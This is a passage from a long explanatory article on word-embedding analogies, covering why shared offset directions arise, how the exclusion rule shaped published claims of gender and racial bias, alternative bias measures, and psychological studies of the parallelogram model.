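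Later studies still often use random pairs as the comparison. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (2025) applies PCA to nine gender pairs in language models and compares the result with ten pairs of random words. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) accepts a direction only if it is more consistent than random pairs from the same collection of images. Such pairs needn't run from one class to the other, so two well-separated clusters could pass the test. That is fine for telling the classes apart, but showing that the same change turns each source into its own target requires a comparison with shuffled partners.

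### How large is the shared part?

Pairing consistency depends only on the ranking of the cosines, so it doesn't measure how much of each offset the pairs have in common. If every true cosine were 0.02 and every shuffled one 0.01, the score would be a perfect 1, although the offsets would be almost at right angles. Real embeddings show a milder version of this. Inflections in dict2vec have half the offset concentration of general knowledge relations in word2vec (0.099 against 0.198), but much higher pairing consistency (0.700 against 0.559).

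Offset concentration gives a better idea of size. Fournier and colleagues average the scaled offsets of a relation to find their common direction and show that the offsets' mean cosine with it is

√(1/N + (N − 1)/N · offset concentration)

For 50 pairs with a concentration of 0.295, the average for inflections, the mean cosine between an offset and the common direction is about 0.56. A typical offset of length 1 therefore has a component of 0.56 along the common direction and 0.83 at right angles to it. The shared part makes up about 31% of the squared length, and the rest is specific to the pair. For the ten gender pairs of Zhang and colleagues, the mean cosine would be about 0.74 and the shared part about 55%.

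These figures are slightly too high because each offset is included in the average it is compared with. Even 50 unrelated offsets would have a mean cosine of 0.14 with their own average, and ten would have 0.32. The figures also include any similarity that comes from the words forming clusters. For general knowledge in word2vec, the formula gives 0.46 for the true pairs and 0.43 for the same words with wrong partners, so nearly all of the shared direction is just the direction from one group of words to the other.

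## Is there a reason to expect a shared direction at all?

Word2vec learns to predict neighbouring words, and nothing in its training refers to pairs such as man and woman. Schluter therefore argues that any regular pairs arise more or less by chance. Swapping the vectors of Dane and Frenchman breaks the analogies that use them but leaves the average similarity among nationalities unchanged. By this argument, nothing in training favours the original arrangement over the swapped one.

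### What the swap changes

The argument works for average similarity, but word2vec's training doesn't optimise that. It adjusts the dot product of each word's vector with the vector of each neighbour. Levy and Goldberg showed in a second paper from 2014 what these dot products would be if the program could fit all of them perfectly:

u_x · v_w = PMI(x, w) − log k

Here v_w is the vector of word w, u_x is the neighbour vector of word x, and k is the number of random words in negative sampling. PMI, or pointwise mutual information, is the logarithm of how many times more often than chance two words occur together:

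PMI(x, w) = log [p(x, w) / (p(x) p(w))] = log [p(x | w) / p(x)]

Suppose "Copenhagen" occurs near "Dane" 20 times as often as chance, and near "Frenchman" exactly as often as chance. The PMI values are then about 3 (log 20) and 0. Swapping the vectors of "Dane" and "Frenchman" leaves the average at 1.5 but makes both values wrong. The same happens with every other word that occurs more often near one than the other. To repair the predictions, we would also have to swap "Copenhagen" with "Paris", "Danish" with "French" and so on, which would restore the analogies too.

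So training does favour the right pairing, because the vectors for "Dane" and "Danish" both have to fit the same Denmark-related neighbouring words. Subtracting one vector from the other cancels much of what they share. But the swap argument still partly holds, because nothing so far requires the remainder to be the same for the corresponding French pair.

### From ratios to parallelograms

Pennington, Socher and Manning suggested a condition for this when they introduced GloVe. For king and queen it is that, for every word x in the vocabulary,

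p(x | king) / p(x | queen) ≈ p(x | man) / p(x | woman)

*RAND-WALK* (Arora, Li and colleagues, 2015) explains why a shared direction is plausible by comparing two ratios. The first is how likely a word is to appear near "king" relative to "queen", and the second is the same ratio for "man" and "woman". Both should be about 1 for neutral words such as "walks" or "food", above 1 for "he" or "Henry", and below 1 for "she", "dress" or "Elizabeth".

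If the ratios are exactly equal, the parallelogram follows in a few lines. Taking logarithms turns the ratios into differences, and the p(x) in each PMI cancels:

PMI(x, king) − PMI(x, queen) = PMI(x, man) − PMI(x, woman)

If the dot products fit PMI exactly, log k cancels as well, which leaves

u_x · (king − queen − man + woman) = 0 for every x

The vector in brackets is therefore at right angles to every neighbour vector. If the neighbour vectors span the whole space, that vector must be zero, so king − man + woman = queen. *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2018) gives this proof and also shows the converse, that under these assumptions an exact parallelogram requires equal ratios for every word.

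The assumptions are strong. A table with 300 numbers per word can't reproduce billions of PMI values exactly. Arora and colleagues found an average error of 17% when they fitted vectors to PMI, and an analogy combines six dot products. They point out that the resulting error exceeds the typical gap between the best answer and the runner-up, so it could in principle make the method choose the wrong word.

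Arora and colleagues argue that a regularity in the text could survive compression into word vectors because each offset has to fit a whole vocabulary at once. With 68,430 words and, say, 300 numbers per word, there are 68,430 equations for 300 unknowns, and errors in different equations largely cancel. They prove that this shrinks the relative error to about √(300/68,430), or 1/15, of its size, ignoring constants. The proof requires the word vectors to be spread fairly evenly in all directions. It also assumes the ratio condition, with some noise, so it doesn't explain why the text has that regularity.

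Ethayarajh and colleagues also derive a prediction testable from word counts. Under further assumptions, the distance between two words depends only on PMI(x, y) + log p(x, y), so if all pairs in a relation have the same offset, this sum must be the same for every pair. Across the Google set's 14 relations, accuracy tended to be lower when the sum varied more between pairs, with a correlation of −0.70.

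| Relation | Variance of the value | Accuracy (input words excluded) |
|---|---|---|
| Better-known capitals | 0.35 | 95.4% |
| Family (the gender relation) | 2.90 | 83.6% |
| Opposites | 3.00 | 55.4% |
| Currencies | 4.01 | 9.2% |

This supports the idea that regular word counts produce regular vectors, but it tests the lengths of offsets rather than their directions. The theorem also requires the four words to lie in one plane and the other two sides to match in length, but these conditions still don't guarantee a shared direction. If man is at (0, 0), woman at (3, 1), king at (1, 1) and queen at (4, 0), opposite sides are equal, but the offsets are (3, 1) and (3, −1), about 37° apart. Frequency may also explain part of the correlation. A country and its currency occurred together a median of only 19 times in Wikipedia, so both their counts and their vectors are unreliable.

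### The paraphrase account

Allen and Hospedales (2019), in *Analogies Explained*, tried to derive the regularity from meaning. In their terms, king paraphrases the set {man, royal} if the words found around king are distributed like the words found where man and royal occur together. For the famous analogy, {king, woman} has to paraphrase {queen, man}. They show that

PMI(queen) = PMI(king) − PMI(man) + PMI(woman) + paraphrase error + dependence error

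where PMI(queen) is the list of queen's PMI values with every word in the vocabulary. For each neighbour c, the paraphrase error is log [p(c | queen, man) / p(c | king, woman)]. The dependence error measures whether the words within each set occur together more or less often than they would independently, and it can cancel if the two sets behave alike.

The equation holds for any four words, even king, man, woman and "banana", because the error terms make up any difference. It explains analogies only if the errors are small for true analogies. Allen and Hospedales define an analogy in a way that requires the paraphrase error to be small, and in the one example they plot, king and queen, the total error is smallest for the right answer. This leaves open whether the analogies in the test sets fit their definition.

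Fournier and Dunbar tested this on text8, a sample of 100 million characters from Wikipedia. They first checked the assumption that word2vec vectors are roughly a linear function of PMI values. For the 10,000 most common words, the correlation between the actual vector and the one calculated from PMI averaged 0.64, which they thought might be good enough.

The paraphrases did much worse. Only 16% of the word sets needed for BATS, such as {king, woman}, occurred together within the five-word window. For the other 84%, the error terms are undefined. Yet vectors trained on the same text with the same window scored about as well on BATS as expected.

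For the sets that did occur, Fournier and Dunbar ranked about 100 million word pairs by how well each paraphrased the first set. If the account is right, {queen, man} should rank near the top for {king, woman}. The average rank of the correct pair ranged from about 730,000 in the best relation to 52 million in the worst. In most relations the average rank was better than the 50 million expected by chance, but millions of unrelated pairs were better paraphrases than the correct one.

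The account concerns true probabilities, and 100 million characters may be too few to estimate how often three words occur together, so the ranks may not count against it. But vectors trained on the same small sample still solved analogies, even though most of the combinations that the account relies on never appeared in it. An explanation based only on how often pairs of words occur together would fit this result better.

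### Words as lists of attributes

In *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) give a reason to expect a shared direction. They derive the ratio condition from a simple model of how words come to occur together, rather than assuming it.

In their model, each word is a list of attributes with two possible values, such as royal or not royal and female or male. If +1 stands for royal or female and −1 for not royal or male, man is (−1, −1), woman (−1, +1), king (+1, −1) and queen (+1, +1). Every combination of values exists as a word, and each attribute affects co-occurrence independently of the others. In the simplest case, where both values of an attribute are equally common, sharing a value multiplies how often two words occur together by 1 + s, and differing multiplies it by 1 − s, where s measures how strongly the attribute matters.

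Suppose s is 0.5 for royalty and 0.2 for gender. King and queen share royalty but not gender, so they occur together 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2 times as often as expected by chance. King and woman share neither, so they occur together 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 times as often as expected by chance. The ratio condition holds exactly. For example, woman occurs near king 0.4 times as often as chance and near queen 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6 times, a ratio of 2/3. It occurs near man 1.2 times as often as chance and near other occurrences of woman 1.8 times, which is also a ratio of 2/3. The royalty factor is the same in the numerator and denominator of each ratio, so it cancels.

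The logarithm matters because it turns the product of factors into a sum. Apart from a constant, the PMI of words i and j becomes

γ₁ · (royalty of i) · (royalty of j) + γ₂ · (gender of i) · (gender of j)

where γ is ½ log [(1 + s) / (1 − s)]. This is just the dot product of two vectors that have one entry per attribute, each equal to ±√γ. Changing a word's gender changes one entry by a fixed amount and leaves the others alone, so the offset from man to woman is identical to the one from king to queen.

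Without the logarithm, multiplying out (1 + s₁…)(1 + s₂…) gives an extra term for royalty times gender. The vectors then need an entry for that product, which is positive for man and queen and negative for woman and king. The table shows the calculation for the same made-up values.

| Word | Vector from logarithms | Vector without logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| man | (−0.74, −0.45) | (1, −0.71, −0.45, 0.32) |
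| woman | (−0.74, 0.45) | (1, −0.71, 0.45, −0.32) |
| king | (0.74, −0.45) | (1, 0.71, −0.45, −0.32) |
| queen | (0.74, 0.45) | (1, 0.71, 0.45, 0.32) |
| king − man + woman | (0.74, 0.45) | (1, 0.71, 0.45, −0.95) |

With logarithms, king − man + woman is exactly queen, so no exclusion rule is needed. Without them, the result has a cosine of 0.74 with king and 0.65 with queen, so king is the nearest word, as it is in real embeddings. An attribute that doesn't act independently is enough to cause this failure.

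The model also suggests that a relation should have a shared direction when it changes the same attribute in every pair, as gender and plurals do. Opposites don't, since hot and cold differ in temperature while big and small differ in size. This fits the very low consistency of dictionary relations in BATS. Other kinds of relation should form other shapes. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) credits the result about parallelograms and discrete attributes to work from 2025, and analyses continuous attributes. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, explain that continuous attributes, such as the season of a month or the location of a city, produce smooth curves and maps. For nested categories, such as owl, bird and animal, they predict and find a series of splits from broad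 groups to narrow ones.

### Noise, missing words and missing pairs

Real text doesn't contain a word for every combination of attributes, and its word counts are noisy. Korchinski and colleagues simulated both problems. In one simulation, they used eight attributes, which give 256 words, and multiplied every co-occurrence value by a random factor. Accuracy could still be excellent even when this typically changed values by a factor of two or three. In another, they used twelve attributes but kept only 15% of the possible words, which removes more than 97% of the co-occurrence table, and added milder noise. Accuracy was again excellent once the vectors had at least twelve numbers.

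We can expect a shared direction because gender affects every row of the table consistently, while independent errors point in all directions. As the vocabulary grows, the gender pattern grows in proportion to the number of words, but the noise grows only with the square root of that number. Adding dimensions to the vectors eventually makes them do worse, because the extra dimensions also capture noise.

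In *Understanding the Source of Semantic Regularities in Word Embeddings*, Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos (2020) removed or altered the sentences containing both words of an analogy pair, such as France and Paris, and analogy accuracy fell only slightly. The same reasoning explains this result. In the model with 256 words, pairs that differ only in gender fill 256 of the table's 65,536 cells, or 0.4%. Deleting them hardly matters, because king's gender also shows in how often king occurs near every other masculine or feminine word. Korchinski and colleagues repeated the deletion in co-occurrence counts from Wikipedia and again found little loss.

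This is also the best answer to the swap argument. The information that pairs king with queen is spread over their relations with the whole vocabulary, rather than mainly in how often the two occur together or how close both are to other royal words.

### Accuracy on Wikipedia

Korchinski and colleagues tested real text using Wikipedia counts for 10,000 words and the Google set. Vectors from the logarithm of the co-occurrence ratio always did better than vectors from the ratio itself, as the model predicts, and their accuracy levelled off as dimensions were added.

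Torii, Maeda and Hidaka (2024), in *Distributional hypothesis as isomorphism between word-word co-occurrence and analogical parallelograms*, found a similar effect with a vocabulary of 10,072 words. Accuracy on the Google questions was below 5% with raw co-occurrence counts from Wikipedia. Taking logarithms of the counts added about 35 percentage points, and compressing the result to 300 numbers per word brought accuracy to about 50%. The method used no neural network, so the structure used to solve the analogies must already be in the counts.

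Torii and colleagues say they excluded the input words. Korchinski and colleagues define accuracy as how often the target is the closest word to the sum, by straight-line distance, in the entire vocabulary, and they mention no exclusion. Excluding the input words makes no difference in their simulations with logarithms and no noise once the vectors are long enough, because the sum then equals the target, but it matters a great deal on Wikipedia. If they applied their definition literally, their Wikipedia scores come from the unrestricted test and are much stronger evidence for parallelograms than the usual scores. If their code dropped the input words, as standard software does, closeness to the source word could account for part of the scores.

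Since the paper leaves this open, its comparisons are more informative than its absolute scores, because the same rule presumably applied with and without logarithms, and before and after the deletion of pairs. But logarithms may also improve a word's nearest neighbours, so more parallel offsets may explain only part of the gain in accuracy. Measuring the offsets directly and comparing them with those of shuffled pairs would test the model better.

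### King and queen in the model and in text

In the model, king and queen differ only in gender. In text, "queen" often means a king's wife rather than a ruler, and it is also a rock band, a chess piece and a kind of bee. Korchinski and colleagues list words with several meanings as a limitation. They assume in their results on noise that the error in each cell is independent, so those results don't cover this case. Text about the band makes "album", "guitar" and "concert" all more common near "queen", and correlated errors like these don't average out.

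Torii and colleagues show that such differences easily break the pattern. They built a toy language of 24 three-word sentences, such as "king live palace", in which the subjects differ in sex, royalty and number. When all sentences were equally common, the subjects' raw counts formed perfect parallelograms. The parallelograms disappeared when the sentences had random frequencies, even though the words and the possible sentences were the same.

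We can estimate how large a departure would produce the angle in the worked example. Let g be the size of the gender entry in the model's vectors, and add an entry of size h for royalty times gender, which allows being female to mean something different for royals. The offsets from man to woman and from king to queen then agree in the first entry and have opposite signs in the second, so the cosine between them is

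(g² − h²) / (g² + h²)

A cosine of 0.44 requires h to be about 62% of g. Once h exceeds 58% of g, the cosine falls below 0.5 and king is nearer to the sum than queen is. This is only an illustration, because the real offsets differ in length and surely in other ways. But it shows that king − man + woman can land closest to king even when there is a genuine gender component larger than everything specific to the pair.

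## How did the exclusion rule shape claims about gender bias?

A program can add the offset from man to woman to any word, not just king. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* did this with occupations in the Google News vectors. Computer programmer gave "homemaker", and doctor gave "nurse" when the example pair was father and mother. The paper presented these answers as sexism that the embedding had picked up from news articles, and they too became classic examples.

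The program could not answer "doctor" to man : doctor :: woman : ?, because the exclusion rule bars input words as answers. Nissim and colleagues argue that if "doctor" is the unbiased answer, researchers should not use a program that can't return it to test this analogy, or call the embedding biased when the program returns a different word.

### The answers with and without the rule

Nissim and colleagues asked three well-known questions using the offset method, the multiplicative formula and the formula from *Man is to Computer Programmer* that searches for pairs of words. The first two gave identical answers.

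| Question | First two formulas, rule on | First two formulas, rule off | Pair formula, 50,000 commonest words | Pair formula, no cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| man : doctor :: woman : ? | gynecologist | doctor | midwife | gynecologist |
| he : doctor :: she : ? | nurse | doctor | nurse | nurse |
| man : computer programmer :: woman : ? | homemaker | computer programmer | none | schoolteacher |

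When the input words are allowed as answers, the first two formulas return the source word every time. With the exclusion rule on, they return "nurse" for he and she but "gynecologist" for man and woman, so they don't produce the most quoted version, "man is to doctor as woman is to nurse".

It is also unclear whether "gynecologist" is a biased answer. The program may have returned the word for a doctor who treats women rather than the female equivalent of a doctor. In the 2019 first version of their paper, Nissim and colleagues list the ten best answers, and several are professions whose patients are women. When they replaced "woman" with "dog", the answer was "veterinarian".

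However, an embedding without gender stereotypes can give a harmless answer even when the exclusion rule rules out "doctor". *Man is to Computer Programmer* describes a way to remove the gender component from words that should be neutral, such as "doctor" and "nurse". Afterwards, the answer to he : doctor :: she : ? changed from "nurse" to "physician". In the altered vectors, every neutral word is equally close to "he" and "she", so the offset method ranks neutral words only by their closeness to "doctor".

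### Searching for pairs

The pair formula takes only an example pair, such as he and she, and looks for both of the other words. This avoids having to choose a source word like doctor, which may already reflect what the researcher expects to find. The score of a pair b, b* is

cos(a* − a, b* − b) if ‖b* − b‖ ≤ δ, and 0 otherwise

The formula ranks word pairs by how parallel their offset is to the offset from he to she, counting only pairs whose vectors are at most a distance δ apart. The researchers set δ to 1, which for vectors of length 1 means a cosine of at least 0.5.

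This formula has a built-in exclusion. Pairing "doctor" with itself gives an offset of zero, which has no direction, and Nissim and colleagues note that such a pair always scores 0. Switching off the exclusion rule therefore makes almost no difference. The last two columns of the table differ because of the vocabulary. *Man is to Computer Programmer* took the 50,000 most frequent words and kept only lower-case words and phrases of fewer than 20 letters, which left 26,377. "Gynecologist" ranks 51,839th in frequency, just outside the cutoff. "Computer programmer" ranks 57,255th, so the pair formula couldn't have produced the analogy in the paper's title. According to Nissim and colleagues, the offset method produced it.

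They also varied the threshold and the cutoff for man : doctor :: woman : ?. The brackets show the minimum cosine each threshold implies.

| Threshold δ | 10,000 commonest words | 50,000 commonest words | 100,000 commonest words | 500,000 commonest words, or all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (0.68) | doctors | doctors | gynecologist | gynecologist |
| 0.9 (0.60) | nurse | nurse | gynecologist | gynecologist |
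| 1.0 (0.50) | nurse | midwife | gynecologist | gynecologist |
| 1.1 (0.40) | nurse | midwife | gynecologist | nurse midwife |
| 1.2 (0.28) | woman | woman | gynecologist | nurse midwife |

As the threshold loosens, the answer shifts from near-copies of the source word to whatever word is most feminine. At 0.5 and below the answer is "doctor", but probably only because no other word within that distance scores above zero. At 1.5 and above it is "she". There is no correct answer to tune the threshold against, so a researcher can get "doctors", "nurse" or "woman" from the same vectors by changing the threshold.

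For the main experiment, the researchers generated 150 analogies for she and he and showed each to ten American crowdworkers. At least five of the ten rated 29 analogies as gender stereotypes, including sewing–carpentry and nurse–surgeon, and 72 as appropriate, such as queen–king. The count of 29 is hard to interpret by itself, because the formula has to output pairs of different words whether or not the embedding is biased. A more informative result is that removing the gender component from the vectors cut the share of stereotyped analogies from 19% to 6%, so most of them depended on that component.

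### Answers from far down the list

*Black is to Criminal as Caucasian is to Police* (Manzini, Lim and colleagues, 2019) extended this work to race and religion, using word2vec vectors trained on about 56 million sentences by American Reddit users. Nissim and colleagues discovered that Manzini's team had meant to ask black : criminal :: caucasian : ?, but had accidentally asked caucasian : criminal :: black : ?. "Police" was among the answers, so the result was the opposite of the analogy in the title. Manzini's team confirmed the mistake, and two later versions of the paper used different examples under the same title.

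If the reversed question also produced an answer that looked like evidence of racism, choosing from the list must have contributed a good deal. Nissim and colleagues used the offset method, with the input words allowed, to check the later examples in the five sets of vectors that Manzini and colleagues had trained. The table shows the average rank of the answers reported in the third version.

| Question | Reported answer | Average rank | Top answer |
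|---|---|---|---|
| asian : laborer :: black : ? | landowner | 3.0 | laborer |
| jew : greedy :: muslim : ? | powerless | 8.8 | greedy |
| muslim : uneducated :: christian : ? | intellectually | 16.6 | uneducated |
| caucasian : hillbilly :: asian : ? | suburban | 60.6 | hillbilly |
| black : homeless :: caucasian : ? | servicemen | 211.6 | homeless |
| christian : familial :: muslim : ? | warzone | 7,172 | familial |

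Manzini and colleagues write that they kept only analogies that appeared in all five sets, which is hard to reconcile with a rank of 7,172. They don't make clear which formula they used, so Nissim and colleagues tried all three. Nissim and colleagues could not reproduce four of the six examples with any of the formulas, even among the top ten answers.

At least one example passes this check. The second version reported jew : journalist :: muslim : terrorist, and "terrorist" had an average rank of 1.6, ahead of the source word "journalist", so neither the exclusion rule nor selective reporting can explain that answer. The paper's main contribution, a method for reducing bias, doesn't depend on the analogies. Manzini and colleagues evaluated the method by measuring the average cosine distance between words for groups and words for stereotypes.

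By then, the president of the Association for Computational Linguistics had shown some of the Manzini paper's examples in the opening speech of its 2019 conference. Research on mental health has used the method too. *Artificial Intelligence in mental health and the biases of language based models* uses the analogy british : depression :: irish : ? and cites the answer, "alcoholism", as a sign of diagnostic bias, although the obvious neutral answer, "depression", is an input word. *Schizophrenia more employable than depression?* takes more care by keeping "Lawyer" and "lawyer" as separate words, so that the capitalised form can stand in for an answer identical to the source word.

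### Is "doctor" an unbiased answer?

In the first version of their paper, Nissim and colleagues claimed that some of the best-known biased analogies were "not supported by the data". In the published version, they dropped that phrase and referred to "possibly non-existing biases". The more cautious wording is right, because an unrestricted answer of "doctor" to man : doctor :: woman : ? is very weak evidence that the embedding is unbiased. An unrestricted search nearly always returns the source word, here "doctor", whatever the embedding contains. It also answers man : king :: woman : ? with "king", and nobody concludes from this that king and queen are equally feminine in the embedding.

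The condition for the target to beat the source word shows how extreme a bias would have to be to appear in this test. Zhang and colleagues give the cosine between computer programmer and homemaker in the Google News vectors as 0.50. For "homemaker" to win with the input words allowed, it would need

(woman − man) · (homemaker − computer programmer) > 1 − 0.50 = 0.50

The left side is the difference between the two words' gender leanings, where a word's leaning is its cosine with woman minus its cosine with man. In the worked example, queen and king differ by 0.25, so homemaker and computer programmer would have to differ by twice as much, or 0.50. Zhang and colleagues calculated such leanings for about 48,000 words and ten gender pairs and found a standard deviation of 0.053, less than a ninth of the required difference. In terms of angles, the two offsets would have to lie within about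 43° of each other, whereas those of ordinary gender pairs are about 60° apart.

Zhang and colleagues nevertheless attribute "homemaker" to similarity rather than bias. Like Linzen, they argue that when the words of the example pair are as similar as man and woman, the answer tends to be a neighbour of the source word, and homemaker is fairly close to computer programmer (random pairs of words have an average cosine of 0.13). They show that the same example pair can also produce correct answers to analogies unrelated to gender. For man : apple :: woman : ?, the program returns "apples". With man and woman as the example pair, it solved 22% of 550 word pairs from the Google set that are unrelated to gender, including 76% of the plurals.

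This shows that getting an answer from man and woman doesn't make the answer gendered. But it doesn't rule out an effect of gender. If only closeness to the source word mattered, swapping man and woman would leave the answers unchanged. Nissim and colleagues made this comparison for doctor, with the input words allowed:

- For man : doctor :: woman : ?, the top ten were doctor, gynecologist, nurse, doctors, physician, pediatrician, nurse practitioner, obstetrician, ob-gyn and midwife.
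- For woman : doctor :: man : ?, they were doctor, physician, doctors, surgeon, dentist, cardiologist, neurologist, neurosurgeon, urologist and Doctor.

Both lists begin with "doctor" but differ considerably after that. The sex of the patients could explain "gynecologist" and "urologist", but not why "nurse" appears only for women and "surgeon" only for men. That difference may partly reflect who holds these jobs, in which case whether to call it bias depends on what the vectors are for. Either way, the embedding associates the two jobs with different genders, which the unrestricted top answer alone does not show.

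### Measuring bias without analogies

Nissim and colleagues stress that embeddings "do encode human biases" and object only to analogies as the way to measure them. Among the work they cite as better evidence is the word embedding association test (WEAT), which Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan introduced in 2017. It measures how much closer a word is, on average, to one set of words than to another:

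association of w = mean of cos(w, x) over set X − mean of cos(w, y) over set Y

A word-association test compares two groups of words, such as those for science and the arts, by their association with male and female terms. It has no exclusion rule, and it can find no difference between the groups. According to *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018), embeddings trained on large public collections of text consistently reproduce biases that psychologists have measured in people. *Man is to Computer Programmer* contains a similar measurement, which got less attention than the paper's analogies. The researchers placed occupations along the direction from "he" to "she", and the positions of the occupations correlated at 0.51 with crowdworkers' ratings of how stereotyped the jobs are.

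Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, show that WEAT can mislead when the word sets are small. With "masculine" and "feminine" as the reference words, "door" is significantly more male than "curtain", but with "man" and "woman" it is significantly more female. They propose taking the dot product of a word's vector with a gender offset scaled to length 1. The table below gives their results for word2vec vectors trained on Wikipedia, averaged over ten gender pairs. Negative numbers mean female, and the middle column gives the values predicted from word counts in the text.

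| Word | Predicted from the text | In the embedding |
|---|---|---|
| king | 0.058 | 0.200 |
| queen | −0.365 | −0.826 |
| doctor | −0.135 | −0.059 |
| nurse | −0.190 | −1.047 |

In this embedding, nurse and doctor differ in gender by 0.99, almost as much as queen and king (1.03). Doctor is close to neutral, so most of the difference comes from nurse. The difference is far larger than word counts in the text would predict, though that prediction depends on constants the researchers had to estimate. Across 68 stereotyped words, the average size of the gender association rose from 0.253 as predicted from the text to 0.450 in the embedding, while for 200 random words it hardly changed. Ethayarajh and colleagues explain that training also draws together words that merely share neighbours, so nurse can become more feminine by sharing neighbours with feminine words.

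These measures also have problems. Zhang and colleagues tested 320 professions with ten gender pairs and found that only about a quarter leaned toward the same gender with all ten. Ethayarajh and colleagues' measure rates "surgeon" as male with the pair she–he but female with woman–man. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) found that bias measured in the vectors is a poor guide to bias in the programs that use them. Averages over many words and several gender pairs are therefore more trustworthy than a score for a single profession, but they still don't show how much harm an embedding would do.

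Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, dismiss gender analogies as "party tricks" and worry more about associations between words that are only implicitly gendered. A program that screens job applications, for instance, could learn from such words to prefer men without ever seeing "he" or "she". To test whether these associations survive after the gender direction is removed, they took the vectors that *Man is to Computer Programmer* had altered and selected the 500 words that had originally leaned most strongly male and the 500 most strongly female. A standard clustering program, given no information about gender, sorted the words into two groups that matched their original leanings with 92.5% accuracy, compared with 99.9% before the alteration. In a second test, a classifier trained on 1,000 such words correctly labelled 88.9% of 4,000 others.

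Some of this may be due to topic. The most male-leaning words include "rookie" and "training camp", and the most female-leaning include "bra" and "breastfeeding", so a program could separate many of them by telling sport from clothing and childcare. But Gonen and Goldberg's point is largely that a program can use such topics to recover gender. Nurse may no longer be closer to she than to he, but it is still close to receptionist, caregiver and teacher. Ethayarajh and colleagues add that removing the offset woman − man from every neutral word guarantees neutrality only with respect to that pair. If policewoman − policeman points in a somewhat different direction, a word can still lean towards policewoman or policeman.

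## Is closeness to the source word an artifact, or part of a good analogy?

The offset method favours answers close to the source word, which isn't necessarily a fault. Queen is close to king largely because both words are about royalty, and an answer to man : woman :: king : ? that had nothing to do with royalty would be wrong. Embeddings alone can't show how close a good answer should be, but psychologists studied how people solve analogies long before word2vec.

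### The parallelogram model

Rumelhart and Abrahamson proposed the arithmetic behind king − man + woman in *A Model for Analogical Reasoning* (1973), forty years before it became famous. In their parallelogram model, concepts are points in a space, and two pairs of words are analogous when the words in one are similar "in exactly the same way and to exactly the same degree" as the words in the other. For an analogy of the form a : a* :: b : ?, the ideal answer lies at b + a* − a, and the closer an option is to that point, the more often people should choose it.

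The points came from people's judgements rather than from text. Nancy Henley had asked people to rate how different 30 mammals were from one another, and the ratings fitted a space with three dimensions, roughly size, ferocity and humanness. Rumelhart and Abrahamson used this space to write 30 analogy problems, and 35 students ranked the four possible answers to each. About 71% of the students' first choices were the option nearest to the ideal point, and fewer than 5% were the farthest option. In rat : pig :: goat : ?, the best answer is cow and the second best is sheep, presumably because a pig is much bigger than a rat. Someone who only looked for the animal most like a goat would probably choose sheep.

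The researchers modeled the chance of choosing an option at distance d from the ideal point as proportional to e^(−αd), and estimated the constant α at 2.9. Under this formula, an option half a unit farther away, about the distance between camel and antelope, attracts about a quarter as many choices. The predicted and actual numbers of choices correlated at 0.93.

A second experiment better separates the effect of the parallelogram from that of closeness to the source word. It used pairs of problems with different words but almost the same ideal point, such as gorilla : deer :: bear : ? and beaver : sheep :: dog : ?. People's answers should differ within a pair if they chose the option most like the source word (bear or dog), but not if they followed the parallelogram. For most problems, the 44 participants' answers hardly changed. The differences were still larger than chance would explain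 (χ² = 109.7 with 60 degrees of freedom), though Rumelhart and Abrahamson trace most of the excess to a few problems.

In the third experiment, 25 people learned three invented animals from analogies alone. After practising on problems such as sheep : cat :: bof : ?, they rated how different a bof was from each of the real mammals. For each invented animal, the ratings correlated at 0.90 to 0.95 with the real mammals' distances from the point the researchers had chosen for it in advance. So people can learn where a concept lies just from its offsets to others.

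All of these problems were multiple choice, and every option was a mammal. As with the SemEval lists, nobody had to search a whole vocabulary for a word of the right kind, so the experiments provide little evidence about the role of closeness in an open search.

### Closeness in people's answers

Later work favoured a simpler rule. If *man* is closer to *woman* than to *king*, the rule selects a word close to *king*; if *man* is closer to *king*, it selects a word close to *woman*. *Parallelograms revisited* (Peterson, Chen and Griffiths, 2020) reports that Sadler and Shoben found in 1993 that this rule predicted people's choices among occupations, such as librarian, better than the parallelogram did.

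This rule has more in common with the parallelogram than it seems. Opposite sides of a parallelogram are equally long, so the ideal point is as far from king as woman is from man, and as far from woman as king is from man. The rule therefore searches around whichever of king and woman is closer to the ideal point, without computing that point.

Peterson and colleagues tested both methods, and plain closeness to the source word, on about 26,000 answers from people. Plain closeness works like the nearest-neighbour baseline for embeddings. They wrote 858 problems, such as answer : riddle :: key : ?, and collected about 30 answers to each from a total of 486 people, who could type any word. Agreement varied by problem, with the most popular answer accounting for between 6% and 100% of the responses.

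For each problem, the researchers ranked every word in the Google News word2vec vectors and in a large set of GloVe vectors, once by closeness to the sum and once by closeness to the source word alone. They then looked up where the human answers fell. Where the two rankings differed, closeness to the source word ranked the human answer higher in 54% of cases with word2vec and 57% with GloVe. The parallelogram ranked the most popular answers slightly higher, but the difference was not significant. Sadler and Shoben's rule came between the other two with GloVe and was no better than the parallelogram with word2vec.

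These wins are narrow, since 50% would be a tie, but a rule that ignores the example pair should lose clearly if people complete analogies by matching relations. Peterson and colleagues suggest that people who felt rushed or confused may have fallen back on similar words, which are easier to think of.

To get around this, Peterson and colleagues asked another group to rate directly, on a scale from 1 to 7, how similar the relation in one word pair was to the relation in another. They kept ratings from 665 people after excluding inattentive participants. The cosine between the two offsets predicted these ratings best for relations like farmer : tractor. It failed completely for synonyms, opposites and "non-attributes" such as harmony : discordant. For synonyms such as car : auto, they suggest that the relation lies in the offset being short, whatever its direction.

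Some judgements don't fit any comparison of offsets. The cosine between two offsets is the same whichever comes first, but people rated the match between angry : smile and exhausted : run 4.8 on average when they saw the angry pair first and 2.4 when they saw it second. An angry person doesn't want to smile and an exhausted person doesn't want to run, so the pairs match if the first one suggests that reading. But running also makes people exhausted, and smiling doesn't make them angry, so the pairs don't match if the first one suggests a cause. Of 500 comparisons, 75 changed significantly with the order, when chance would produce about 25. An embedding gives each pair of words only one offset, even if the words are related in several ways.

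### Producing an answer and judging it

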